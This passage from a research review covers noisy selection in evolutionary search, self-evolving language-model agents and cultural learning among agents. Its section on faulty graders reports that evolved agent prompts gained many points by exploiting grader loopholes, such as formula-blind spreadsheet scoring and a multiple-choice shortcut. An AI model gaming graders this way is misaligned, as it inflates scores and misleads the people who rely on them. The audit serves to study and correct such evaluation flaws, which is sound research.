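The answer changes if the number of generations is fixed. A little retesting then helps, but a lot reduces the gain. Suppose the designer has 160 tests for one generation and wants to keep ten agents. Testing 160 agents once gains about 1.8 points, testing 80 agents twice gains 1.9, and testing 20 agents eight times gains only 1.3.

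Wang and Lu (2026), in *Depth over Fidelity in Fixed-Budget Noisy Evolution Strategies*, reached a similar conclusion by experiment. An evolution strategy draws candidates from a probability distribution, ranks them and shifts the distribution towards the best. With 15 candidates per generation and a budget of 4,000 tests, it can run about 266 generations if it tests each candidate once, but only 26 if it tests each one ten times. On 15 benchmark functions where noise often scrambled the ranking, methods that preserved the number of generations generally ended closer to the optimum than those that retested every candidate five or ten times. Wang and Lu suggest this is because retesting uses much of the budget on candidates near the cut-off, where the gaps between candidates are smallest.

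They also replaced the hard cut-off with weights proportional to each candidate's estimated chance of belonging in the top group. A version that switches this weighting off when rankings look stable won 86% of its comparisons against tenfold retesting, but only 54% against the ordinary method with single tests. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from not retesting.

The same trade-off appears when language models write algorithms and a program tests them on a pool of problems. *AdaEva* (2026) reports that testing every candidate on the full pool generally made the least progress for a given budget. When a search method called EoH was applied to the travelling salesman problem, full testing used nearly the whole budget to reach a result that other strategies reached in the first third. The exception was a benchmark with problems that varied widely, where full testing did moderately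 well and testing on only a few problems often misranked the candidates. An adaptive rule that tested many candidates briefly and a few thoroughly set a suitable depth of testing automatically.

Theorists have studied how populations cope with noise on much simpler problems, such as OneMax, where a solution is a string of n zeros and ones and its quality is the number of ones. The simplest evolutionary algorithm keeps one string, flips some bits in a copy and replaces the string with the copy unless the copy scores worse. If the evaluation sometimes misreads bits, this algorithm stays efficient only when misreadings happen at most about once every n/log n steps.

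Producing several copies per step and choosing the best makes the search far more robust to noise. Antipov, Doerr and Ivanova (2024), in *Already Moderate Population Sizes Provably Yield Strong Robustness to Noise*, proved that the algorithm can then tolerate a constant probability of misreading while slowing by at most a constant factor. The number of copies only has to grow with the logarithm of n, the number of bits, so going from a thousand bits to a million roughly doubles the copies needed. In a different model with bell-shaped errors, *Runtime Analysis of the (μ + 1)-ES in a Homogenous Progress Model* (2026) found that severe noise slowed small populations by several orders of magnitude, and that the best population size grew with the noise.

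Retesting is sometimes a better remedy than a larger population. In *Analysis of Noisy Evolutionary Optimization When Sampling Fails*, Qian, Bian and colleagues (2018) note that this is true on OneMax with bell-shaped errors, then construct cases where the reverse holds. They also prove that too much retesting can make a manageable search exponentially long. In their example, quality is the number of ones before the first zero, and each evaluation flips one randomly chosen bit before counting. With ten bits, the perfect string averages 4.5, because every flip damages it. A string with a single zero at the end averages 4.6, because one of the ten flips repairs it. Enough retesting makes the algorithm reliably prefer the worse string, because the average error differs between strings and, near the optimum, reverses their ranking.

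Researchers disagree about whether the program should retest the current best agent or keep its old score. Antipov and colleagues retest it at every step because of the winner's curse, in which a parent with a lucky score can block its successors for a long time. In the running example, suppose the best of 100 agents keeps its score of 11.2 points above average. A newcomer that is truly two points better than this parent would beat that score only about 4% of the time, but would win 64% of the time if the program retested the parent.

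However, *Analyzing Evolutionary Optimization in Noisy Environments* (2013) found that the simplest algorithm tolerated much less noise when it retested the parent. *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It* (2024) also argues against retesting, because alterations usually change quality more than noise changes the score, so a real improvement soon beats a score that was high by luck. This is plausible when each error shifts the score by about a point, but much less convincing when the errors are twice as large as the differences between agents, as in the running example.

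### When milder selection does better

*Selection of the fittest or selection of the luckiest* (Talyigás, Paparella and colleagues, 2025) models a population over many generations. Each newcomer inherits its parent's quality plus a random change, its score is that quality plus random error, and the K highest scorers out of N become the parents of the next generation. Reducing K speeds up improvement only to a point, beyond which the population improves more slowly. The breeder's equation suggests keeping as few agents as possible, but it describes only one generation.

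When K is very small, the cut-off is so high that almost no agent passes without exceptional luck. The few exceptionally good agents mostly have ordinary luck, so selection discards them. With a larger K, the best agents pass even without a lucky score.

Talyigás and colleagues derived the best K in the limit of a huge population, for errors with somewhat heavier tails than a bell curve. For 100,000 agents, their formula gives a K of about 46 if the scoring error is twice as large as the typical inherited change, 316 if three times as large and 1,000 if four times as large. These figures are only a rough guide, because real populations approach the limit very slowly as they grow. If the error is smaller than the inherited changes, the harshest selection is still best.

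Overly harsh selection also reduces variety. When the error is three times as large as the inherited changes and K is below its best value, two randomly chosen agents typically have a common ancestor only about three generations back. Testing each agent only once leaves more error in the score, so a designer who does this to run more generations should usually keep more parents.

### When noise helps

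Noise is not always harmful, because it preserves variety over one generation. In the running example, keeping the top half cuts the variance in quality from 4 to 3.5, but with perfect scores the variance would fall to about 1.5. Talyigás and colleagues found that, in the long run, reducing the noise lowers variety when selection is harsh enough to favour the luckiest, but raises it when selection reliably keeps the best.

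Noise can also help a population leave a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves. *Analysing the Robustness of Evolutionary Algorithms to Noise* (2018) proves this for a search that flips one bit at a time. Suppose strings with 15 zeros score better than strings with 20, but strings with 16 to 19 score worse than both. Without noise, a search that reaches 20 zeros stays there. With noise, a string with 19 zeros sometimes appears to score better, so the search accepts it and can climb from there to 15. On a problem with many such valleys, this search is much faster than a noise-free algorithm that can flip several bits at once, because the latter has to cross each valley in a single jump.

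The example was chosen to favour noise, but a misjudgment can also send the search back to an earlier optimum. *Analyzing Evolutionary Optimization in Noisy Environments* gives a condition under which noise makes a problem easier or harder, and conjectures that noise needs attention only when the problem is easy or moderately difficult.

Noise can also change which agents do well. In the simulated gene networks of *A Reexamination of Noise-Driven Robustness Evolution in Gene Regulatory Networks* (2026), the best fitness rose more slowly under stronger noise, and under the strongest noise no network reached the maximum within 200 generations. But up to a point, noise also raised the fitness of the worst networks, probably because it disturbed the networks themselves, so selection favoured those that still worked when disturbed. Errors made only in recording the score would not have this effect.

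## Whether evolving language-model agents can identify their own improvements

Many language-model agents now evolve while the model's weights stay frozen. Only the text and code around the model change. These include its prompt, its notes on past tasks, its "skills" (short written guides to a kind of task) and its harness (the program that gives the model tools and carries out its actions). In each round, a language model called the proposer reads records of earlier attempts and writes a new version. The system then tests this version on a set of tasks and usually keeps it if it scores higher than the current one.

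This process meets Lewontin's three conditions because versions differ, each new version keeps most of its parent's text, and the score determines which versions have descendants. But most of these methods keep only one current version or a small set, so one mistaken choice affects everything that follows, whereas a society of 20 agents can tolerate a few weak members. The versions also don't usually interact. *SelfSearch* (2026) describes something closer to a society, with two lineages of agents that can read each other's records. In one generation, one lineage wrote a text-search tool and the other a tool for reading records. In the next, each copied the other's tool.

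In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) argue that when such a method stops improving, the problem is the test rather than the proposer. They argue that proposers already write better versions, but most of the improvements are too small for the tests to identify. They define the resolution of an evaluation as the smallest true improvement that it can reliably tell from noise. Their evidence covers seven methods, six models and four main benchmarks, with 1,030 independent runs of evolution and over 2.1 million test attempts.

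### How many runs a comparison takes

Separate runs of the same method from the same starting version end with different versions, because the model's output is partly random. Scores also differ when a designer tests the same final version more than once. Let τ be the standard deviation of true quality across the final versions of separate runs, and σ the standard deviation of the error in one evaluation. (In the earlier examples, τ measured differences between agents in one population.) When a designer runs a method once and tests the result once, the score has variance τ² + σ².

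Zeng and colleagues use this to calculate how many runs of each method a researcher needs in order to detect a true difference of Δ points between two methods. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% false-alarm rate, the number is

N ≥ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (τ² + σ²) / Δ².

On Terminal-Bench, for example, a benchmark of command-line tasks with automatic checks, a single result typically has a standard deviation of about 4.1 points, so the variance is about 16.8. The constants in the formula multiply to 15.7, so a difference of 3.4 points requires 15.7 × 16.8 / 3.4², or about 23 runs of each method.

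Across 171 results from nine papers, new methods led their strongest competitors by a median of 3.4 points. None of these results came with an error estimate, and only six were averaged over more than one run of evolution. A quarter of the leads were 1.2 points or less, and detecting a 1.2-point lead on Terminal-Bench would take 181 runs. Some benchmarks need far fewer runs. On SpreadsheetBench, where agents edit workbooks, five runs are enough to detect a 3.4-point lead.

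If two methods were each run once on Terminal-Bench, one that is truly 3.4 points better would score higher about 72% of the time. Choosing among several methods is harder. When Zeng and colleagues simulated one run for each of four methods, the best method scored highest only 33% of the time, compared with 25% for a random guess.

Testing each final version many times reduces σ, the test error, but not τ, the variation in quality between the final versions from separate runs. On Terminal-Bench, this would cut the number of runs needed from 23 to about three, because most of the variation there is test error. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based world, it would only cut the number from 19 to nine, because more of the variation there comes from differences in quality between the final versions.

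### Better skills exist, but one test rarely finds them

To test how much a proposer's skills could help, Zeng and colleagues had a model study attempts at ten Terminal-Bench tasks and write 100 skills. They then tested each skill 16 times on each of ten other tasks. The average success rate was 49.2%, and choosing the best skill for each task raised the estimated rate to 61.8%.

Most of this rise comes from the winner's curse. When the researchers simulated 100 equally good skills and analysed them the same way, the highest estimate still reached 58.4%, so only about 3.4 points of the rise reflect real differences between skills.

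Even this figure depends on the limit the researchers set on how strongly the analysis pulls each skill's estimated success rate towards the average. Lowering the limit reduced the excess to 2.2 points, which chance could explain, and removing it raised the excess to 6.4 points.

One skill had a success rate of 57.5% across all ten tasks, 8.3 points above the average skill, and Zeng and colleagues present it as helping on many tasks at once. But the standard error of 160 pass-or-fail results can be as large as 4 points, in which case the luckiest of 100 equally good skills would score about 10 points above the average by chance. The pool probably does contain better skills, but the improvements are small. A proposer that wrote much better skills would also solve the problem, because even a noisy test could detect them.

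For the selection experiment, Zeng and colleagues built another pool of 100 skills and tested them on 11 tasks. The selection rule used one attempt per skill on each task, and the researchers estimated each skill's true quality from the remaining attempts. The rule picked the better of two skills 49.7% of the time. Language-model judges that read the full record of an attempt did no better, at 45% to 49%. About 31% of the skills in the pool were worse than no skill, but they made up 62% of those the rule accepted. The 62% figure is uncertain enough that the rule may have done no worse than random choice.

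Some of this failure follows from simple arithmetic. If each skill gets one pass-or-fail test and a coin flip settles ties, the better skill wins with probability

1/2 + Δ/2,

where Δ is the difference in success rates. A 4-point advantage gives the better skill a 52% chance. No selection rule that uses only these results could do much better.

Real evolution runs provide more evidence for comparing candidates because they average over several tasks. In the Terminal-Bench runs, each candidate that reached validation was tested on 18 tasks. Zeng and colleagues measured the error on 53 tasks, and scaling it to 18 tasks gives about 7 points. With that error, a candidate that is 3.4 points better than another would win about 64% of the time, which is well above chance, but the worse candidate would still often be chosen.

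The stronger evidence therefore comes from complete runs. Zeng and colleagues retested every version from eight runs of each combination of two methods and two models, eight times on each validation task. The scores recorded during evolution had risen by 6.9 to 9.0 points, but on retesting the changes ranged from +0.4 to −3.2 points, a gap that the winner's curse also explains.

Although runs of the same method all began with the same version, their true quality also diverged. By the last round, it had a standard deviation of 2 to 5 points, about as large as the published differences between methods. The runs were short, with only three rounds for one of the two methods on Terminal-Bench, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen over fifty.

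### Large gains and faulty graders

Even if tests can't identify small improvements, papers report gains of 10 to 40 points. Zeng and colleagues examined the largest reported gains on twelve benchmarks. For most of the benchmarks, they searched the evolved text for the one instruction that best explained the gain and added only that sentence to the original agent. Across 27 combinations of model and benchmark with a reported gain above 3 points, this one sentence recovered a median of 90% of the gain.

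Many of these sentences worked around a fault in the grader:

- The SpreadsheetBench grader read formulas without calculating them, so every formula counted as an empty cell. Telling the agent to write values instead of formulas was worth around 30 points.
- On AIME 2025, a set of competition maths problems, the grader accepted only a bare whole number. The unevolved GPT-5.6 Luna agent scored 11.5% with this grader and 80.3% with one that recognised equivalent answers.
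- LiveMathematicianBench asks which of five statements is the strongest that one can prove. In 85 questions, one option said that a stronger result existed, and it was the correct answer every time. An agent could answer these questions without reading the mathematics.

When the researchers repaired the graders and rescored the same agents, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8. The large gains mostly did not return when they reran evolution with the repaired graders.

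SpreadsheetBench is a particularly good test of the hypothesis. With the faulty grader, all eight runs of one method produced the rule that the agent should write values. With the repaired grader, the same rule still raised the score by about 6 points, because the software that recalculated the workbooks couldn't handle some functions. But on a validation set of 39 tasks, 6 points is only two or three tasks. Of 12 agents that evolved with the repaired grader, only two kept the behaviour, although half had the rule in their text. The two sets of runs used different models, so the comparison isn't perfect, but it fits the claim that evolution finds an improvement only if it is large compared with the noise.

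Some large gains were real. On HotpotQA, where an agent must combine information from several articles, 5 to 8 points of improvement remained after the repair because the evolved prompt helped the agent find more of the relevant articles. On ALFWorld, two methods that edit harness code improved two of the models by 16 to 32 points. The starting agent kept only the last two steps of its history, and changing this setting alone raised the score by 29 points in one run.

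So noisy selection can find a large improvement whether it comes from the agent or from a loophole in the grader. A designer who has already fixed an agent's obvious defects has more reason to suspect a large gain, because fewer real ones remain to be found. The audit covers only the largest gains, and the researchers chose each sentence after reading the evolved text. The audit shows that one sentence was usually enough to produce the gain, but the rest of the text may also have been useful.

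### Other evidence on variance and compounding

Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, studied agents that write notes after each task and use them in later ones. They compared two note-writing methods with an agent that had no memory, on three web-browsing benchmarks, and ran every experiment three times. With notes, the spread between runs was larger in 17 of 24 comparisons, smaller in five and the same in two. Three runs give only a rough estimate of spread, so the overall pattern is more informative than any single comparison. A likely cause is that each note depends on how earlier tasks happened to go, so early luck affects everything the agent writes later.

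Task order mattered even more. In its original order, one benchmark started with easy tasks, and the better of the two methods gained 1.5 points, which could be due to chance. When Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks, the agent scored 4.5 points worse than without memory. Some notes recommended actions that were impossible in a browser, such as calling an API (an interface that lets programs exchange data directly). Giving the note-writing model clearer instructions and better feedback recovered only 31% of the loss. Ye and colleagues had deliberately supplied accurate scores, so noisy scores are not the only problem; an agent can also draw the wrong lesson from an accurate score.

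Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026), in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, asked whether a second round of optimisation builds on the first. They optimised agents on 12 hard Terminal-Bench tasks, tested them on those tasks plus ten new ones, and then optimised them again on all 22.

| Method | 12 tasks, after first round | 22 tasks, after first round | 22 tasks, after second round |
|---|---|---|---|
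| No optimisation | 62.5% | 56.8% | 56.8% |
| GEPA (rewrites prompts) | 70.8% | 54.5% | 72.7% |
| Meta Harness (edits harness code) | 66.6% | 68.2% | 59.1% |
| RELAI-VCL (rejects changes that break solved tasks) | 79.2% | 72.7% | 77.3% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that gains compound only when the method rejects changes that break tasks the agent could already solve. RELAI-VCL is their own company's product, and each agent attempted each task only twice. Judging from the table, GEPA's agent succeeded in 7 of 20 attempts at the ten new tasks after the first round, only three fewer than the unoptimised agent. On the same new tasks, Meta Harness succeeded in 14 attempts and RELAI-VCL in 13, so RELAI-VCL's higher score on all 22 tasks at that stage came from the tasks it had already trained on. Its final lead over GEPA is two attempts out of 44. The GEPA prompt is better evidence than these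 scores that the method overfitted, because it grew from five lines to 103 in the first round and appeared to contain details of specific tasks.

The effects of a bad change can also persist after it is removed. In *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had an agent add every skill it wrote to a shared pool. Its success rate rose from 48% with 35 skills to 62% with 105, then fell to 50% with 179. Deleting eight harmful skills recovered only 2 percentage points, because the agent had used them as references when it wrote later skills. When each skill had to pass several checks before it entered the pool, the success rate rose in every round and reached 72% with 37 skills.

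The 95% intervals are again wide, at about 30 percentage points. On 25 tasks that were not used during the evolution, the checked skills raised the original model's success rate from 32% to 44%, a difference of three tasks. It is unclear why the checks worked. One of them compared performance with and without a skill on only 14 tasks, so it was unlikely to detect a small harm. Some of the benefit may come from having fewer skills. A control that rejected skills at random would help to test this.

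Some methods are more stable. *Evolve as a Team* (2026) evolved a team of agents from scratch three times. On a set of software tasks, the evolved teams scored 53.1% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points, compared with 42.7% for a team that didn't evolve. A 10-point gain is easy to detect with so little spread. On another benchmark, the gain was only 3.1 points with a spread of about 2, so confirming it would take around eight runs rather than three.

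Improvements would compound more easily if better agents also made better changes to themselves. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) looked for this effect in runs of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which coding agents rewrite their own code. Changes made by better agents didn't improve scores any more than changes made by weaker ones, and the average effect of a change worsened over the generations. Self-editing did have a clear advantage on a set of software tasks, where 49% of the agents' attempts to edit themselves produced a working agent, compared with 33% when the initial agent did all the editing. *Hyperagents* (2026) reports more encouraging results from a later version of the system. Agents that had already improved in other domains learned maths grading faster than the initial agent, although the confidence interval for their final score ran from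 0.55 to 0.72.

### Where gains accumulate

The candidate-level evidence in *The Resolution Hypothesis* comes only from Terminal-Bench, and both pools of skills came from one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Other tasks may have less noise or allow larger improvements.

Zeng and colleagues point to program evolution as a possible exception. It evolves the program that solves the task, rather than the instructions of an agent that will attempt it. Other researchers have reported steady gains this way in code for graphics chips, in the ARC-AGI-2 reasoning puzzles and in programs that play Atari games. A deterministic program gives the same answer to the same input every time, so σ is close to zero and even a tiny improvement on the test cases is visible. The improvement may not carry over to other cases, and a deterministic grader can have the same loopholes as any other. The exception fits Zeng and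 colleagues' hypothesis, but they didn't run experiments on program evolution to test it.

Agents can also accumulate improvements in their own code. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), a system proposed 99 rewrites of a research agent over eight days and accepted seven. The agent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 of a human-designed agent. The accepted rewrites were spread over most of the run, with the last at step 85. Two further runs also improved. The grades came from data that the agents couldn't use while working on their solutions, which makes simple overfitting less likely. But the system used the same grades to choose between agents, so part of the rise could be luck.

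How much agents improve also depends on the model. *Agent Plasticity* (2026) tested leading models over repeated rounds of self-improvement in chess, Go, Hex and the dungeon game NetHack. Some made large, lasting gains on fresh playthroughs of the same games, while others changed little. The gains often carried over only partly to stronger opponents or harder settings.

### Repeated tests and stricter acceptance rules

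The most direct way to reduce noise in a score is to repeat the test. Zeng and colleagues ran one method 16 times, for up to eight rounds per run, and scored each candidate on the average of 16 attempts per task instead of a single attempt. The average final score rose from 61.4% to 64.4%, and the best agent's score rose from 64.8% to 72.7%. With single attempts, a current version that had scored well by luck sometimes blocked its successors, and evolution stalled within four rounds.

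This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier result that single tests and more generations are a better use of a fixed budget. The repeated tests used about 16 times as many attempts per candidate, and Zeng and colleagues didn't compare them with a run that used the same number of attempts for extra rounds. A remedy that needs fewer attempts is to retest only the current version in each round, as Antipov and colleagues do, which would take roughly twice as many attempts as single tests.

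A designer can also demand stronger evidence before accepting a change. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) proposes a rule that works like a series of bets. The program gives the candidate and the current version the same problems, and ignores those that both solve or both fail. It starts with a stake of 1, multiplies the stake by 1.5 whenever only the candidate is right, and halves it whenever only the current version is right. It accepts the candidate if the stake reaches 20. Eight wins without a loss are enough, but a candidate with one loss needs ten.

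If the candidate is no better than the current version, the stake doesn't grow on average, so the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. This holds however often the program checks the results, so the program can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The limit applies to each candidate separately, so a run that tests 100 candidates that are no better could still accept about five.

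ZayxShawn tested PACE on small Qwen2.5 models that evolved their prompts, mostly on school maths problems. In one experiment, no large improvement was available and the models' answers were partly random. The usual rule, which keeps any version with a higher score, accepted 13 to 21 changes per run. Separate tests showed that 72% to 100% of these changes brought no improvement, and the smallest model lost 4.9 points under this rule. PACE accepted less than one change per run and left performance almost unchanged. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of problems did about as well, so most of the benefit seems to come from using any statistical test.

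PACE misses small improvements. In the main experiments on whether it could find a real gain, the available improvement was over 50 percentage points. When ZayxShawn reduced it to 18 points, PACE captured 14 of them on average. If the program uses each of its 40 test problems once, a candidate needs an observed lead of at least 20 points to pass.

More problems wouldn't necessarily help, because with these bets the stake tends to shrink unless the candidate wins more than 63% of the problems on which the two versions differ. Suppose they differ on 20% of problems and the candidate is truly 3.4 points better. It then wins on 11.7% of problems and loses on 8.3%, a win rate of 58.5%. PACE would usually reject this candidate however many problems it used. Smaller bets could detect the improvement, but would typically need around 1,000 problems. An acceptance rule can prevent an agent from getting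 worse, but detecting the improvements that Zeng and colleagues found in their pool would still require a great deal of testing.

Checks on an agent's behaviour may supply more information per attempt than a pass-or-fail result. Zeng and colleagues measured how often an agent could see the error messages when it checked its own work. This measure had 13 to 57 times less variance between attempts than the pass-or-fail result. Low variance alone doesn't make a measure useful for selection, though, because the true differences between candidates may be just as small. In another comparison, evolution with one harness method made agents 18 percentage points less likely to test a file straight after editing it. The change was much too large to be noise, yet the researchers detected no difference in how many tasks the agents solved.

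## Copying from peers and building up knowledge over generations

An agent that evolves alone has to discover every improvement itself, but one in a society can also copy what others have found. How well copying works depends on whom the agent copies, how it copies them, and whether it adds anything of its own.

### Whom to copy, and by which route

An agent may copy a peer at random, or it may copy one with a higher score, which is called payoff-biased copying. In conformist copying, a newcomer's probability of adopting the majority's method is higher than the share of agents that already use it. Prestige-biased copying favours peers whom many others already watch or copy, whatever their scores.

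Suppose method A is truly 2 points better than method B, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 4 points. An A-user then outscores a B-user 64% of the time, as in the earlier example. The chance that a newcomer adopts A depends on the copying rule and on how common A already is.

| Whom the newcomer copies | If 5% use A | If 60% use A |
|---|---|---|
| A random peer | 5% | 60% |
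| The higher scorer of two random peers | 6.3% | 67% |
| The majority among three random peers | 0.7% | 65% |

With perfect scores, the second row would be 9.8% and 84%, so noise removes almost three quarters of the benefit of payoff-biased copying. Conformists don't use scores, so noisy ones can't mislead them, but conformity nearly eliminates an improvement that is still rare.

Conformity works much better when agents have first judged for themselves. If 25 peers have each compared the two methods once, and each has a 64% chance of being right, the majority is right about 93% of the time. If all 25 copied the same agent, the majority is no more reliable than that agent.

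Copying by prestige can fail in the same way. Suppose the first newcomer chooses between one A-user and one B-user and copies the higher scorer, and every later newcomer copies whoever has more followers. The whole society then settles on the worse method 36% of the time, however many agents join. Copying the highest scorers can cause a different problem by spreading risk-taking.

In *Knowledge Transmission and Improvement Across Generations do Not Need Strong Selection*, Bourahla, Atencia and Euzenat (2022) distinguish three routes of transmission: vertical, from parent to child; oblique, from an older agent to an unrelated newcomer; and horizontal, between agents of the same generation. If agents copy only their parents, a method spreads no faster than the lineage that carries it. Copying peers can spread a method through the whole population within a generation, but those peers may know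 as little as the agent copying them. In a simulation by Acerbi and Parisi (2006), which Bourahla and colleagues describe, neural networks improved over the generations when the best 5% of the previous generation taught them, but not when their only teachers were the best 5% of their own generation, who were also novices.

### Rogers' paradox

Alan Rogers's *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (1988) showed with a simple model that a society of copiers need not do better than a society of individual learners, even though copying usually takes less effort than learning.

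Suppose the right behaviour earns 1 and any other behaviour earns nothing. The environment changes in 10% of generations, making all the old behaviour wrong. An individual learner always finds the right behaviour but loses 0.2 to the effort of learning, so it earns 0.8. A copier avoids this loss by adopting the behaviour of a random member of the previous generation. It is right only if that agent was right and the environment has not changed since.

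Let p be the share of copiers and q the average share of agents with the right behaviour. A copier is right with probability 0.9q and a learner is always right, so

q = (1 − p) + p × 0.9q.

Solving for q gives a copier an average payoff of

0.9 × (1 − p) / (1 − 0.9p).

When copiers are rare, they earn 0.9, which is more than the learners' 0.8, so copying spreads. As it spreads, more agents copy from other copiers, whose information may be several generations old. If copiers made up 80% of the population, they would earn only 0.64. When about 56% of agents copy, both types earn 0.8 on average, the same as if nobody copied.

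Choosing better agents to copy doesn't solve the problem by itself. If copiers always found the best available agent, they could become more common before their advantage disappeared. But as long as some individual learners remain at equilibrium, those learners still earn 0.8, and copiers earn the same.

The average rises if the same agent can both copy and learn. Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007), in *Critical Social Learning*, proposed an agent that copies first and learns for itself only if the copied behaviour proves unsatisfactory. In the example, such agents would need to learn only in the 10% of generations when the environment changes, and would earn 0.98 on average. Even if each agent misjudges the copied behaviour 30% of the time, the average payoff is 0.89, and an agent that always copied would earn only 0.86 in that population.

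Agents can also choose when to copy. Suppose learning lowers the payoff by 0.1 for the half of the agents with easy problems and by 0.6 for the half with hard ones. If everyone learns, the average payoff is 0.65. If only the agents with hard problems copy, it is 0.86, and no agent could do better by switching. Boyd and Richerson made the general point in *Why Does Culture Increase Human Adaptability?* (1995) that copying raises a population's average fitness only if it reduces the fitness lost to individual learning or makes that learning more accurate.

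### The social learning strategies tournament

Rogers' model has only two behaviours to choose between and two fixed types of agent. In *Why Copy Others?*, Rendell, Boyd and colleagues (2010) tested a much wider range of strategies by inviting people to submit them to a computer tournament, which received 104 entries.

Each simulated population had 100 agents and 100 possible behaviours. A few behaviours had high payoffs and most had low ones, and any behaviour's payoff could change between rounds. In every round, an agent made one of three moves. It could innovate, which revealed the payoff of a new behaviour. It could observe, which gave it an inaccurate report of another agent's behaviour and its payoff. Or it could exploit a behaviour it already knew, which was the only move that earned a payoff. Agents died at random, and agents with higher average payoffs were more likely to produce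 the replacements.

Copying took as long as innovating and gave less accurate information. The most successful entries still relied heavily on copying, and the winner, *discountmachine*, did almost all its learning that way. Most theory had predicted that the best strategy would mix copying and innovating.

Copying won because agents filtered information for one another by using the best behaviour they knew. Suppose each agent knows five behaviours, drawn from an exponential distribution with an average payoff of 10. The best of the five pays 22.8 on average, so an observer who picks a peer at random sees a behaviour that pays, on average, more than twice as much as a random discovery. This filtering requires agents to know which of their own behaviours pays best. If noise hides this from them, the behaviours they display will be closer to average.

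*Discountmachine* also gave less weight to old information. If payoffs have a 5% chance of changing each round, a behaviour that yielded 40 twenty rounds ago has only a 36% chance of being unchanged, so its expected payoff now is about 21. A behaviour that yielded 25 in the last round is a better choice.

Rogers' paradox persisted in the tournament. When Rendell and colleagues ran populations of a single strategy, some of the strongest copying strategies did worse than entries they had beaten, because they had depended on other strategies to find new behaviours. *Modelling cultural evolution* (2026) gives the usual rule of thumb that heavy copying is beneficial as long as enough agents keep learning and exploring on their own.

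### Reinforcement learners that build on their predecessors

Copying has a larger benefit if newcomers add to what they copy. Suppose each newcomer retains a share h of its predecessor's knowledge and adds an amount a of its own. Knowledge then rises over the generations until it levels off at

a / (1 − h).

If each newcomer adds 1 unit of knowledge, the limit is 10 units when newcomers retain 90% of existing knowledge, 20 when they retain 95%, and 100 when they retain 99%. *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning* (2025) reports similar sensitivity in a model where learners pass messages of limited capacity to their successors. A difference of a fraction of a bit could determine whether knowledge kept accumulating or reached a plateau. Small differences in how well agents communicate might therefore explain large differences between societies.

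Early work on reinforcement learners looked at a single act of copying. In *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, first released in 2022, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues trained agents to imitate an expert in real time. The agents moved through simulated 3D worlds, where they had to visit goals in an order that differed from world to world. During training, an expert that knew the order was present only part of the time. The agents learned to follow the expert in worlds they had never seen and to continue from memory after it disappeared. They could also follow a human player, although they were trained without human data.

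Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, extended this to a chain of generations. Their tasks included guessing a hidden sequence of digits, finding goals on a small grid and visiting them in a hidden order, and planning routes between cities whose positions the agents couldn't fully see. Each agent had several attempts at the same problem. It could watch the previous generation throughout the first attempt, less often in later ones and not at all in the last. Its weights stayed fixed, so it held everything it learned about the problem in its internal memory. The next generation generally watched the best agent of the one before.

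These agents had first learned how to learn from others by training beside an oracle, a program that could see the answers but made errors at a rate the researchers chose. In the digit task, agents that trained with a very accurate oracle accumulated less knowledge in later generations. Cook and colleagues attribute this to the agents relying too much on copying, since they had little reason to explore for themselves. Agents that trained with a very unreliable oracle never learned to make good use of others. The best error rate depended on the task. In the grid task, where an agent has to find and follow another agent, more accurate oracles worked better, though perfect ones still didn't work well.

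With a suitable oracle, later generations outperformed single agents that had the same total experience. This is stronger evidence that knowledge builds up over generations than rising scores alone, since scores could also rise because a chain of agents has more time to learn than its first member. In the digit task, later generations even outperformed the noisy oracles that had trained them.

In a second version of the experiment, each generation was a newly initialised network that trained in the presence of the previous generation's best one. On the digit task, a single generation of accumulation beat a network that trained alone for five times as long. Copying probably explains only part of this gain, because networks that train for a long time can become stuck on what they learned early, and each new generation starts fresh. Cook and colleagues found that periodically resetting the last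 layers of a network that trained alone also helped, although combining resets with accumulation worked best.

### Later experiments with written knowledge

Since then, much of the work has moved to language models, which can pass on explanations as well as behaviour. In *Language and Experience* (2025), agents played ten video games. Each agent had only two lives, after which it wrote advice for its successor, and the chain ran for ten generations. Scores rose in all eight games that the agents had not already mastered in the first generation, though in two of them later generations sometimes did worse than earlier ones. Each agent had one teacher, so one unlucky game or one piece of bad advice could set back the whole chain. One of those two games was a puzzle in which a single wrong push could make the level impossible to finish, so an agent with good advice could still score badly.

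Checks on what enters the shared record can prevent some of these setbacks. *The Ratchet Effect in Silico* (2025) describes a population of different language models that propose solutions to reasoning problems. A solution enters the shared memory only if all the peers checking it agree that it is correct, and the models then train on the memory's contents. The population made cumulative gains on four benchmarks. If checkers make mistakes independently, three checkers that each accept a wrong solution 20% of the time would all accept it only 0.8% of the time. If they all ran on the same model and made the same mistakes, the figure could be close to 20%, which is a good reason to use different models.

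Language-model agents with frozen weights can also leave knowledge in their surroundings. In *TerraLingua* (2026), artifacts such as written records remain in the environment after their creators die. Survival and reproduction determine which agents are present, while the artifacts carry culture separately. For knowledge to accumulate, agents must also copy the records accurately and keep the useful ones.

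Agents can learn things from others that they couldn't have produced themselves. In *GlossoGen* (2026), groups of language-model agents developed new languages, and new agents could learn some of them, including some agents that couldn't construct such a language on their own. *GlossoGen* concludes that existing models already have the foundations for cumulative culture. The finding supports this for transmission, but open-ended accumulation would also require each generation to keep improving on what it received.

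Research on simpler learners has also continued. In *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference* (2026), agents searched for rewards in an environment whose layout could change. Those that observed an expert learned things that helped them in new layouts, without trying to infer what the expert believed or wanted. In *Emergence of agriculture in an artificial society of reinforcement learning agents* (2026), agents discovered farming through trial and error, provided they valued delayed rewards enough to water plants and spread seeds. Social learning then stabilised the practice. However, the simulation represents social learning as cloning, so a newcomer copies another agent completely and can't combine ideas from several.

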